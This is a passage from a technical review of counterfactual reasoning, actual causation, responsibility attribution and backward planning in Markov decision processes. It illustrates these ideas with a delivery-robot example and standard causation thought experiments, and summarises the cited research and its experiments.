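Lally and colleagues therefore add a second rule, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under this rule, observing an outcome can't make that outcome less likely in the imagined episode, and it can't make an outcome that could have occurred but didn't more likely. The rule restores 0.4 and 0.6 in their example and narrows the probability of state 2 to between 0.5 and 1 in the four-state example. It is also an assumption about the mechanism, and data can't confirm it. They recommend dropping the rule where an expert judges that it doesn't apply.

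### Reporting a range

An analyst who has no good reason to pick one mechanism can report the range across all of them. If the observed outcome had probability p, and the imagined outcome has probability r under the alternative action, then without further assumptions its hindsight probability lies between

max(0, (r − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, r / p).

For the late robot, p is 0.2 and r is 0.6, so the range is 0 to 1. For an on-time arrival by the short route, p is 0.8 and the range is 0.5 to 0.75.

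Better records can narrow the range. Suppose that it snows on 10% of mornings, that snow always makes both routes late, and that the log includes the weather. On a snowy late morning, the probability that the long route would have been on time is 0 under every mechanism. Half of the short route's late mornings are snowy, so the long route would have been on time on at most half of them. On late mornings without snow, the probability can still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

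Computing ranges is harder when decisions follow one another and the analyst can't see the true state. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) used numerical optimisation to compute lower and upper bounds for such a system, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. The difficulty is the number of possible mechanisms, because each value of the noise corresponds to a table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. There are only four such tables for the robot's choice, the four types of morning, but there are 10⁴⁰ for a world with ten states and four actions.

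Lally and colleagues prove that when the agent observes the full state and there are no hidden confounders, the optimisation reduces to short formulas like the one above. These remain exact when the analyst adds the assumptions of stability and monotonicity. Building a model of the imagined episode with these formulas was 4 to 251 times as fast as sampling from the Gumbel-max model. Across five test environments, the average width of the ranges went from 0.08 in a grid world with little randomness to 0.55 in a more random version. Without the two assumptions, the widths were 0.10 and 0.65. The width therefore depended mostly on how random the environment was, and the assumptions reduced it only a little.

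Ranges can also guide the choice of actions. Lally and colleagues look for the policy with the highest guaranteed return, which is its return in the imagined episode under the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. Over 100 observed episodes, this policy had a better average worst-case value than the policy chosen with the Gumbel-max model in all five environments, for example −81 against −230 in the more random grid world. The comparison favours their method by design, because their policy maximises the quantity they measure. The guarantee also makes the policy cautious. In the random grid world, it kept to the observed actions unless a change was sure to help, while the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better and sometimes much worse.

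The formulas assume the transition probabilities are known, but an agent has to estimate them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, start from an interval for each probability and find bounds that hold for every value in the intervals and every mechanism. Suppose the robot knew only that the short route is on time on 75% to 85% of mornings and the long route on 55% to 65%. After an on-time arrival by the short route, the range for the probability that the long route would also have been on time would widen from 0.5–0.75 to about 0.40–0.87. More driving would shrink the intervals and bring the range back towards 0.5–0.75, but could not narrow it beyond that. The paper also describes how to find the fewest changes of action that would have reached a desired return whichever model is true. This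 keeps an analyst from attributing a failure to a decision that mattered only under one mechanism.

### When the real episode stops informing the imagined one

An imagined episode drifts away from the real one over many steps. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) found in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that, under the Gumbel-max model, the observed episode can then stop having any effect on the imagined one without the analyst noticing.

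Suppose the real robot is held up at a bridge in the town centre, where it could have stayed on the bridge or reached the market square. The imagined robot is on the ring road, where it could stay in the roadworks or reach the next roundabout. The Gumbel-max model attaches a separate random number to each of these four places. The hold-up is evidence only about the numbers for the bridge and the square, so the imagined robot's chances are the same as in an ordinary simulation. Kazemi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the two robots have no possible next state in common. In these cases, when an analyst presents a result as "what would have happened that morning", it is an ordinary what-if answer about mornings in general.

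Their remedy is to restrict which actions the imagined robot may take. In the strict form, an action is allowed only if at least one of its possible next states is also a possible next state of the real robot at that moment. An algorithm removes all other actions before the search for a better course. This can leave almost nothing except the real path, which is useless if that path ended in disaster, so a looser form requires the overlap only once every k steps. A larger k permits better outcomes that depend less on what happened. In tests on a grid world, an epidemic model and a clinical simulation, they found policies that were optimal or nearly so and still influenced by the observed path.

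The restriction keeps a what-if answer from being mistaken for a hindsight one. But the loss of influence comes from the Gumbel-max model's independent random numbers, and the data don't require it. A storm that delays the robot on the bridge would probably delay it on the ring road too. When the possible next states don't overlap, stability and monotonicity impose no constraint, so Lally and colleagues' range is as wide as it would be without them. The Gumbel-max answer is a single point inside that range. A designer who believes that weather links the two roads can give weather its own variable, with an equation that doesn't depend on the choice of route. The imagined trip then has the real morning's weather, however far the paths diverge.

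### Keeping the laws and changing the morning

All these methods imagine that the robot took the other route and hold the morning's luck fixed. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, formalise a different kind of question, in which the equations stay as they are and the starting conditions change. In their example,

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := X + Y + U_Z,

and the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The noise terms must therefore be 1, 1 and −1. What if Y had been 3? The usual method replaces the equation for Y with the constant 3 and keeps the noise, so X stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. In a backtracking counterfactual, Y must reach 3 through its own equation. Perhaps U_Y was 2, which again gives Z = 3. Perhaps U_X was 2, in which case X is 2 and Z is 4. Or both were 1.5, and Z is 3.5. To choose among these, von Kügelgen and colleagues need a further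 ingredient, a measure of how close two sets of starting conditions are, with a preference for small changes.

The two kinds of counterfactual can give different answers. In Schulte and Poupart's game, a player who is close to the goal and doesn't shoot must be injured, so the usual counterfactual gives a shot zero chance of scoring. The backtracking counterfactual keeps the rule that only healthy players shoot, so if this player had shot, they would have been healthy and had a one-half chance of scoring. That answer is sensible for a coach who wants to know what a shot would have revealed about the player, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to blame the player for not shooting. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard the two kinds as suited to different tasks and consider backtracking useful for diagnosis, such as working out what would have had to be different about the morning for a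 late parcel to have arrived on time.

Backtracking leaves q uncertain because we must know the laws to keep them fixed. If a coin toss picks the robot's route, the smallest change that puts it on the long route is a different toss result with the same traffic. The answer is then 0, 0.6 or 1, depending on the mechanism, as before.

### Counterfactuals that an agent can measure

An agent can collect data on some counterfactuals, so it doesn't need to assume a mechanism for them. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) characterises the counterfactual probabilities that can be derived from ordinary experiments. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that a cleverer experiment can measure others. It starts from the physical limit that each unit, such as a patient or a morning, can go through each causal process only once, and it calls a counterfactual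 *realizable* if an agent can sample from it within that limit.

The key technique is to record what someone intends to do and then randomise what they actually do. In the clinic described earlier, where the physician reserves treatment A for the oldest patients, an ordinary trial randomises treatment without recording the physician's intentions, and shows that A cures 40% of all patients. A trial that records them first shows that A cures half of the patients for whom the physician intended B, while B cures a quarter of them. This second trial can answer the question "What would A have done for the patients who were due to get B?" even though the question mentions two conflicting treatments, because each patient receives only one. No experiment can answer the question if we add "and who did not recover on B", because recovery would have to run its course twice in the same patient.

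In other cases an experimenter can show different values of the same variable to different processes. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine an auditor who suspects that an automated system issues speeding tickets partly because of a car's colour. Colour might also affect how fast people drive. The auditor can edit footage of a blue car to make it look red, and so measure how the system would treat a red car driven exactly as the blue one was.

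A learning agent can earn more reward by recording its own inclinations. Under a decision criterion from Bareinboim and colleagues, the agent chooses the action with the best expected result given the action it was inclined to take. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a person who logs in to a social media platform by computer or phone each evening and tries to stay within a time limit, while the platform exploits their hidden preferences. The person succeeds on 65% of days by following inclination, 70% by choosing at random, and 75% by taking the inclination into account. Success rises to 80% if the person also logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear before deciding which device to use. These gains depend on the inclination carrying information that the agent cannot otherwise see. Schulte and Poupart argue that a program usually has access to everything behind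 its choices, and an agent with that access would gain nothing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* extends the approach to larger sets of such actions and gives algorithms that discard redundant or inferior ones while keeping an optimal one.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that without assumptions about the form of the equations, no set of realizable experiments determines a counterfactual that is not itself realizable. Full hindsight questions, such as how probable it is that a different action would have changed an observed outcome, are of this kind, but the extra data can still narrow the range of possible answers. For a patient who received B in the clinic and didn't recover, applied to the clinic's records and an ordinary trial, the paper's formulas put the probability that A would have cured the patient between 0 and 0.67.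 Recording the physician's intentions as well raises the lower limit to 0.33, which is the true value in this example. For the late robot, the same experiment leaves the range at 0 to 1, because a random number picks the robot's route and its intention therefore carries no information about the traffic.

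## What it means for one decision to have caused an outcome

A hindsight counterfactual compares one decision with one alternative. Most outcomes follow several decisions, and even an analyst who knows what would have happened under every alternative can struggle to identify which decisions caused the outcome. We first assume that the analyst has this knowledge because they know both the equations and the episode's noise.

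### When either mistake was enough

The usual starting point is the *but-for test* from the law, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, counts an event as a cause if it passes this test, but shows that some causes fail it.

The test can fail when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the outcome. One morning, the robot had 20 minutes to spare, but it had skipped its overnight charge and had to stop for half an hour to recharge. It also lost half an hour by driving into a street closed for a market. If it had charged overnight, the market would still have made it late, and if it had avoided the market, the recharging stop would have. Neither mistake passes the test, although the parcel would have arrived on time if the robot had avoided both.

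Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It takes a structural causal model with the noise fixed at the episode's values. A set of events X is then an actual cause of an outcome if three clauses hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. If we change the events in X, and hold some set W of other variables at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen. W can be empty.
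3. No smaller part of X satisfies clauses 1 and 2.

When W is empty, clause 2 is the but-for test. Suppose C is 1 if the robot skipped the charge, M is 1 if it drove into the market street, and L is 1 if it was late. L is 1 whenever C or M is 1.

- *The skipped charge alone.* Clause 1 holds. For clause 2, set C to 0. M is still 1, whether we hold it there or leave it alone, so the robot is still late and the clause fails.
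- *The market street alone.* Clause 2 fails in the same way, because C is still 1.
- *Both together.* Clause 1 holds. Setting C and M to 0 makes the robot punctual, so clause 2 holds with W empty. Clause 3 holds because neither mistake satisfies clause 2 alone.

The actual cause is therefore the pair of mistakes, and each mistake is *part* of a cause. Halpern remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

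The 2001 and 2005 versions let W take values that it did not have in the episode. We can then imagine that the robot avoided the market, in which case the skipped charge decides whether it is late. Each mistake is therefore a cause by itself under these versions, but they need an extra clause to rule out the absurd causes that they would otherwise allow. The 2015 version distinguishes this situation from another that the older versions treat the same way. If the robot had had 40 minutes to spare, it would have been late only because the delays added up to an hour, so each mistake would pass the but-for test and be a cause by itself.

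### Causes that cut off other causes

Holding variables fixed matters when one cause prevents another from taking effect. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, but most people would call it the cause.

The same thing happens to the robot if its battery dies for good before it reaches the market. With only C, M and L, the model can't distinguish this morning from the one with two half-hour delays, so the cause is again the pair. To separate them, we add a variable for whether the battery died on the road and another for whether the market delayed the robot. The market did not delay it, because the robot never got there. If we change the skipped charge to a full one and hold the market delay at its actual value, "no", the robot arrives on time, so the skipped charge is a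 cause. Changing the route leaves the battery dead, so the route is not a cause.

The extra variables describe a real difference between the two mornings, but adding variables can also change the answer when the episode stays the same. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that a match and a lightning strike would each have started alone, which has the same structure as the two half-hour delays. Suppose the model also records whether the robot was late because of the recharge only, the market only, or both. We can then hold "recharge only" and "market only" at "no", and each mistake becomes a full cause. If we add only the "market only" variable, the skipped charge is the sole cause and the market is not part of any cause.

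Halpern considers this a strength, because the choice of variables reflects which distinctions the analyst cares about. But two engineers can agree on every fact about the morning, and on whether the robot would have been late in every case, and still name different causes. The causes that a program finds automatically therefore depend on the variables someone chose for it. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and he defends the 2015 version because it is useful on standard examples.

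### Dividing the blame

Hana Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* measures how much an event contributed to an outcome by how close it came to being decisive. In its simplest form it is 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. For the skipped charge, n is 1 because the robot would also have had to avoid the market, so the skipped charge has a responsibility of 1/2.

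The *Shapley value* instead divides a fixed total among the mistakes. To calculate it, we start from a morning with no mistakes and add the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order. A mistake's Shapley value is the share of orders in which adding it turns an on-time arrival into a late one. Causal Agent Replay, a tool for finding the step that made a language-model agent fail, also uses Shapley values.

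The two measures agree on the original morning but can differ on others. In the last row of this table, the robot has 40 minutes to spare, the recharge adds 30 minutes, and the market and a wrong turn add 15 each.

| Morning | Actual causes (2015 version) | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two delays is enough | The pair | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both delays are needed | Each delay by itself | 1 each | 1/2 each |
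| The recharge and at least one of two short delays are needed | The recharge; the pair of short delays | Recharge 1, short delays 1/2 each | Recharge 2/3, short delays 1/6 each |

Shapley values always add up to 1 here, which is convenient for dividing a cost, but they are the same in the first two rows. Responsibility is more useful to an engineer who can fix only one thing, because a value of 1 means that fixing that thing alone would have saved the delivery. However, responsibilities can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total.

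In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) show that responsibility and the Shapley value are closely related. They average responsibility over many imagined changes, dividing each contribution by 1 plus the number of other variables changed. Without that division, the average estimates a Shapley value. They also point out that the usual Shapley methods score variables one at a time and so miss causes made up of several variables.

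### Why the agent chose the action

Nashed and colleagues use these definitions mainly to explain choices. Their causal model represents how an agent in a Markov decision process calculates its action from the state features, rewards and transition probabilities. The outcome to explain is that the policy picked one action rather than another.

The MeanRESP algorithm uses the older, more permissive definition of a cause. To score a candidate cause, such as the time left before a breakdown, it first gives some of the other variables new values that leave the action unchanged. It then varies the candidate too and records how often the policy's action changes. The score is higher when the action changes often and few other variables had to be changed.

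*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) tests the algorithm on nine scenarios in which a robot moves through the same small grid towards several goals and can break down on the way. In one scenario, the robot turned left when it was two steps from failure. The time to failure scored 0.85, the robot's position 0.68 and its being on an ordinary square 0.60. These scores make sense because the robot would have broken down if it had headed straight for one of the goals.

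Another pair of scenarios revealed a badly designed reward. When the robot received a small penalty for repairs, the rewards at two of the goals were both causes of its turn, with scores of 0.30 and 0.55. When it received a small reward for repairs instead, the goal that had scored 0.30 was no longer a cause, because the robot could collect reward by repairing itself over and over and would never visit that goal. In a separate study, 189 people preferred the method's explanations to those of three simpler methods, although this preference doesn't establish that the explanations were correct.

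The scores depend on whether the analyst uses the 2001 or the 2005 version of the definition, counts all sets of accompanying changes or only the smallest, and adjusts for how many values a variable can take. Nashed and colleagues find no basic principle for choosing among these options, and the version of the definition can change which variables count as causes. They also stress that the method cannot explain why an action with random results had the result it did, so it could explain why the robot chose the short route but not why the parcel was late.

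### When later decisions react to earlier ones

To find the causes of an outcome, an analyst needs a model of the episode with a variable for every state and action. Changing an early action in this model may also change later actions, because the agents choose them in response to what they observe.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem for several agents that act together, each with a limited view of the situation. In one of its examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

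If we remove the first poisoning, the policy makes the assassin use the second chance, and the victim still dies. The victim survives only if we change the first action and also hold the second at "do nothing". A but-for test on sets of actions therefore identifies the cause as "poisoned at the first chance and did nothing at the second", which oddly makes doing nothing part of the cause of a poisoning. Halpern's definition avoids this by holding the second action at its actual value, "do nothing", so that only the first poisoning counts as the cause.

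Halpern's definition gives the odd answer in another example. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote.

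Moving the antidote has two different effects. It saves the victim if the assassin's action stays fixed, but changes nothing if the assassin can react, because the effect that passes through the assassin cancels the direct effect.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes account of what each agent knew. It starts from a smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined episode, and a background condition otherwise. In the water example, the assassin would have found clean water at the second chance, so doing nothing is a background condition and the first poisoning is the cause. In the wine example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is not part of any smallest set.

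Halpern's own remedy for odd causes is to disregard imagined episodes that are less normal than the real one. This works when an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, since poisoning without the antidote would be out of character. Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that the remedy excludes too much in the wine example. An assassin who wants to kill would not normally poison a drink that contains the antidote, so every imagined episode in which the victim survives is abnormal, and the death has no cause under this rule.

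They also found a problem with responsibility. When they extend the Chockler–Halpern measure to agents, an assassin who would have used the second chance has a responsibility of 1/2, because saving the victim requires two changes, while an assassin who would have given up after the first chance has a responsibility of 1. An agent could lower its responsibility by being more persistent. Their alternative doesn't count an agent's own background conditions, so both assassins have a responsibility of 1. It also averages over all the causes of an outcome instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest value.

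Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game for two teams of two, in which the team with the higher combined bid wins each round's prize. The pair of agents under study followed fixed rules. For each of five deck sizes, the researchers analysed 50 games that this pair failed to win. In games where the pair made 12 decisions, under Halpern's definition, usually at least two actions counted as parts of causes when the agent would have had different information in the imagined game. Under the but-for test, there were usually at least three such actions. Correcting the problems the researchers had identified changed the agents' responsibilities, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure.

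These figures show that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play and not only in invented stories. They don't show that the new definition is right, because its own requirements determine what counts as an error. One simple game also shows that an outcome can have many causes. All four players bid the value of the prize in all five rounds, and the game ended 0–0. Under the new definition, there were 19 minimal changes to the agents' play that would have won the game, counting different background conditions separately. In several of them, an agent gives up the largest prize in the first round to save a high card. The larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the measure included more of this information.

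Finding these causes required a search through all the agents' alternative actions, limited to sets of at most four. Some such search is hard to avoid, because Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but every known exact method can take exponentially long to find one. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses random trials to choose which alternatives to examine further.

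### When luck is unknown

All these verdicts depend on the assumption that the analyst knows the noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and use the Gumbel-max model in their experiments. An analyst who doesn't know the noise can only assign a probability to whether a different decision would have changed the outcome, and therefore to whether the decision caused it.

The robot's choice of the short route was a but-for cause of its lateness only if the long route would have been on time that morning. The probability that the choice was a but-for cause is therefore the probability of this in hindsight, which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the mechanism. A definition of cause can't remove this uncertainty, because it starts from a model that already specifies whether the long route would have been on time.

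In *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr avoid the problem by using what-if probabilities to find the actions in a recorded history that mattered most for some final condition, such as winning a game. An action's *importance* score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the probability that the condition will hold k steps later if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy, minus the average of that probability over the other available actions.

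For the condition "late", the short route has an importance of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, because it makes lateness less likely than the long route does. The value is the same under every mechanism, even the one in which taking the long route would certainly have avoided lateness that morning. Importance is therefore identifiable even when an actual cause may not be, but it measures whether an action tended to produce the outcome, not whether it did so on this occasion.

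### Explaining long histories

Importance can be calculated without reference to hidden noise, but calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. If each action can lead to three different states, there are up to 3⁴ = 81 possible continuations over four steps and 3¹² = 531,441 over twelve. Saulières and colleagues cite their earlier proof that the calculation is *#W[1]-hard* in the length of the history. This gives computer scientists strong reason to believe that the running time of any exact method grows as a power of the problem's size, and that the power itself rises with the length of the history.

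Their solution is to work backward in short stretches. In their example, Bob works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and at the end of the day he is not hungry.

1. Take the last few actions, here the last four, and find the most important one for the final condition. For Bob this is eating.
2. Look at the state just before that action and find a small set of its features that makes other states at least as promising. Bob was hungry and had a full fridge.
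3. Make those features the new condition, and repeat with the preceding stretch. The most important action for being hungry with a full fridge is shopping.

The explanation is that Bob went shopping and then ate. Because each stretch has a fixed length, the number of continuations no longer grows rapidly with the length of the history. Finding the right features is also a hard counting problem, but its difficulty depends on the number of features in a state, not on the length of the history. In practice, Saulières and colleagues settle for one adequate set of features and test each feature on only ten sampled states, so the conditions are approximate, although the importance score for each condition is exact.

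The method was applied to a walk across a slippery frozen lake, a game of Connect Four, and four drones that spread out to observe an area. Each history had twelve actions, and the explanations took between 2 and 13 seconds. In Connect Four, three of the four moves that the method selected helped to build the winning diagonal, although it used "win" as the condition only for the last three moves. On the lake, the most important actions in the last two stretches scored about 0.11 and 0.10, but all scores in the stretch before that were close to zero because the condition had become so specific that no action was likely to bring it about. The method requires a known transition function and a deterministic policy.

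Saulières and colleagues warn that each step back finds only a possible cause of a possible cause, so the link to the final outcome can become weak. It can even disappear, as in the wine example. The bodyguard put the antidote in the water, so the assassin poisoned the wine, which killed the victim. But the victim would have died wherever the bodyguard had put the antidote.

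## Experiments on planning backward from a surprising outcome

An agent can use a backward model to learn as well as to explain. When something unexpected changes the value of one state, the agent uses the model to generate states that could have led there and corrects their values too. This is backward planning, where *planning* means any computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data.

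### One late morning, step by step

Suppose Market Street and Station Road both lead from the depot to a bridge, and the customer lives just across it. The robot values the depot, both streets and the bridge at 0.8. It takes Market Street, meets a long queue on the bridge and arrives late. With a step size of 0.5, the ordinary temporal-difference rule lowers the bridge's value to 0.4. The other values don't change, because nothing surprising happened before the bridge.

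The robot now plans backward. In the version that Chelu and colleagues use, the update is

V(p) ← V(p) + α B(p | s) [r(p, s) + γV(s) − V(p)],

where s is the state the robot is planning from, p is a possible predecessor, r(p, s) is the predicted reward for the step between them and B(p | s) is the probability that the backward model gives to p. An agent can also sample one predecessor from the model and leave B out of the rule. Suppose the robot usually reaches the bridge by Market Street 60% of the time and by Station Road 40% of the time, and there is no discounting.

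| Planning from | Its value | State to update | B | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.40 | Market Street | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Bridge | 0.40 | Station Road | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Market Street | 0.68 | Depot | 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Station Road | 0.72 | Depot | 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Without planning, the depot's value would not change until the third morning. An eligibility trace would have updated the values of the depot and Market Street on the first morning, but not the value of Station Road, which the robot didn't use that day.

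### From Dyna to learned backward models

Richard Sutton introduced the general idea of learning from imagined steps in 1990, in an architecture called Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna agent picks a remembered state and an action at random, predicts the result with a forward model, and updates its values as if the step had really happened. But the state it picks may be unrelated to what has just changed.

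*Prioritized sweeping*, which two groups published in 1993, solves this with a queue. When a state's value changes, the agent adds its predecessors to the queue and updates those with the largest expected changes first. In the example, Market Street would come before Station Road. In small problems, the agent can look up predecessors in a table of past transitions. For large problems, *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) identifies the need for a reverse model as the main bottleneck and suggests learning an approximate one from data. Researchers had begun learning such models with neural networks by 2018.

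### Funnels, fans and a maze

Chelu and colleagues asked in 2020 which kinds of environment favour each direction of planning. They built artificial chains in which states form levels and each step leads to a random state in the next level. In the funnel arrangement, the successive levels have 500, 50 and 5 states, and in the reverse arrangement they have 5, 50 and 500. The agent received a random reward on reaching the last level, and the researchers measured the error in its value estimates, averaged over 20 runs.

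Backward planning did better than forward planning in the funnel and worse in the reverse arrangement. A second set of chains had two levels, with sizes that changed in steps from 500 states leading to 5, through 5 leading to 5, to 5 leading to 500. As the sizes changed, the advantage shifted from backward to forward planning, both with learned models and with the true ones.

In a funnel, one new outcome is relevant to hundreds of earlier states, and a backward model can update all of them. When each state has hundreds of possible successors, a backward update moves the state's value towards the value of only one successor. For instance, if Station Road also led to a tunnel, the bad news from the bridge would make the road's value too low until updates from the tunnel balanced it. A forward model can average over all the successors at once.

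The experiments compare the planners per real step, not per unit of computation. After a step in the 500-to-5 chain, the backward planner can change up to 500 values, while the forward planner changes one, using an average over 5 successors. Each method therefore does more computation in the arrangement where it performs better, which probably explains part of its advantage.

The second test was a maze of 48 squares with a reward at the goal. Chelu and colleagues made it unpredictable in one of three ways: half of the moves went to a random neighbouring square, the goal gave its reward only half of the time, or it did so only a tenth of the time. Random moves led to errors in the learned models, but these errors harmed backward planning less than forward planning. Backward planning also found a good policy faster when the goal gave its reward half of the time. When the goal gave its reward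 a tenth of the time, even the backward model was too inaccurate to help.

The experiments also compared planning from the state the agent had just left with planning from the state it had just entered. When the agent was also learning directly from experience, backward planning worked better from the state just left, and forward planning from the state just entered. Direct learning changes the value of the state just left, so backward planning from there can pass the change to earlier states, as in the bridge example. When the agent learned only by planning, both results reversed, because planning then had to make the first correction to that value.

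Chelu and colleagues relate backward planning to counterfactual learning, but the update only requires an estimate of what led to the outcome. It does not require the robot to work out whether Station Road would have been better on the morning of the queue.

### Why a wrong backward model may do less harm

The maze result supports an earlier argument in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) that errors in a backward model do less harm during planning than errors in a forward model. If a forward model wrongly predicts that a dead-end street leads to the customer, planning raises the value of a real street, and the robot drives into it. If a backward model wrongly predicts that the robot could have reached the customer from a street that doesn't exist, planning raises the value of a place where the robot will never have to make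 a decision. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that the two directions should work equally well once the model is accurate.

The argument is weaker when the backward model outputs a real street that doesn't lead to the customer, because that street's value also becomes wrong.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested backward planning in a small grid world with four rooms. They compared it with forward planning and with *experience replay*, in which the agent stores real transitions and learns from them again. Backward planning learned faster than forward planning, both when moves were reliable and when 20% of them went to a random neighbouring square. With reliable moves, backward planning matched replay early on but was slightly worse later, while forward planning caught up with replay after 2,000 episodes. With unreliable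 moves, forward planning never found the best policy. The researchers suggest this may be because their forward model sampled the next state and the reward separately, so some of the combinations it produced were impossible. If so, the problem was with this particular model, not with forward planning in general.

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, showed that planning backward is not enough by itself. They propose that planning does harm when it moves the value of a real state towards the value of an imagined one. If the imagined state is impossible, the agent never visits it, so experience can't correct that state's value.

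A backward planner can make this mistake too. Starting from a real square, it may imagine an impossible square before it and then another real square before that. If it works one step at a time, it updates the value of the second real square using the value of the impossible one. The proposed remedy is a multi-step update, which adds up the predicted rewards along the whole imagined path and then uses the value of the real square where the path ends.

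One experiment compared forward and backward planning in BorderWorld, a 42 × 42 grid surrounded by squares that the agent can't enter. The models were deliberately given false transitions into the border, and all values started at 1, so the border looked attractive. Over 250,000 steps and 30 runs, agents kept heading for the border when they used one-step forward planning, multi-step forward planning, or one-step backward planning that continued past the first predecessor. Multi-step backward planning succeeded, and so did one-step backward planning that stopped after one predecessor.

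BorderWorld was built to produce this failure, so the researchers also tested the methods on three standard small problems, using neural-network models learned from 100,000 samples. In Catcher and Puddleworld, multi-step backward planning did best, and the three methods that had failed in BorderWorld did worse than Q-learning, a standard method that uses no model. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, every method except multi-step forward planning beat Q-learning. One-step backward planning that stopped after one predecessor did well in CartPole and Catcher but worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread information too slowly there.

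### Starting from a goal

*Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (Edwards et al., 2018) plans backward from a goal that the agent knows in advance, rather than from a surprising outcome. The agent imagines steps back from the goal and adds them to its stored experience, so its value estimates near the goal can improve before it has ever reached the goal.

Edwards and colleagues tested the method on square grids with sides of 5, 10, 15 and 20, with the start and goal in opposite corners, and averaged the results over ten trials. Its advantage over the same learning algorithm without imagined steps grew with grid size. It also outperformed that algorithm on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with three discs, although it did less well than with two, possibly because of overfitting. At first the backward model has been trained only on the area around the start, so it may generate paths that pass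 through walls near the goal. Edwards and colleagues argue that these paths still lead the agent in the right direction, and that the agent corrects the model when it runs into the walls.

In *Recall Traces*, Goyal, Brakel and colleagues (2018) start from the best states the agent has found so far. A backward model generates paths that could have led to those states, and the agent learns to imitate the actions on those paths instead of updating values. They first tested the agent with a perfect backward model in four-room grids. The benefit grew with the size of the grid. In the largest, with sides of 19, all runs with recall traces succeeded, while several runs of the ordinary agent failed.

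Later experiments used learned models on simulated robots. With recall traces, a four-legged robot learned to reach more than 63% of a U-shaped maze in 155 training steps instead of 275. Recall traces also sped up two established algorithms on standard walking and running tasks, although one comparison used only two runs of the ordinary algorithm. These problems are much larger than the grids, but the experiments test imitation of imagined paths, so they don't show that the kind of value updates Chelu and colleagues studied would work at that scale.

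*Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) trains one agent to work backward from solved positions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Copying this agent's moves in reverse can hurt the forward agent, according to the paper. The forward agent instead gets hints about how its position relates to positions on the backward paths, and learns which hints are useful.

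### When the policy changes

A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so its backward model goes out of date. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspect this is why their backward planner fell behind replay late in training. Early episodes are long because the agent wanders, so they contribute most of the transitions, and their influence on the model takes many episodes to fade.

The damage from an outdated backward model depends on how random the environment is. If each action always has the same result, the model still generates real transitions, but with the wrong frequencies, so the agent updates some states too often and others too rarely. If results are random, the agent's value estimates become wrong.

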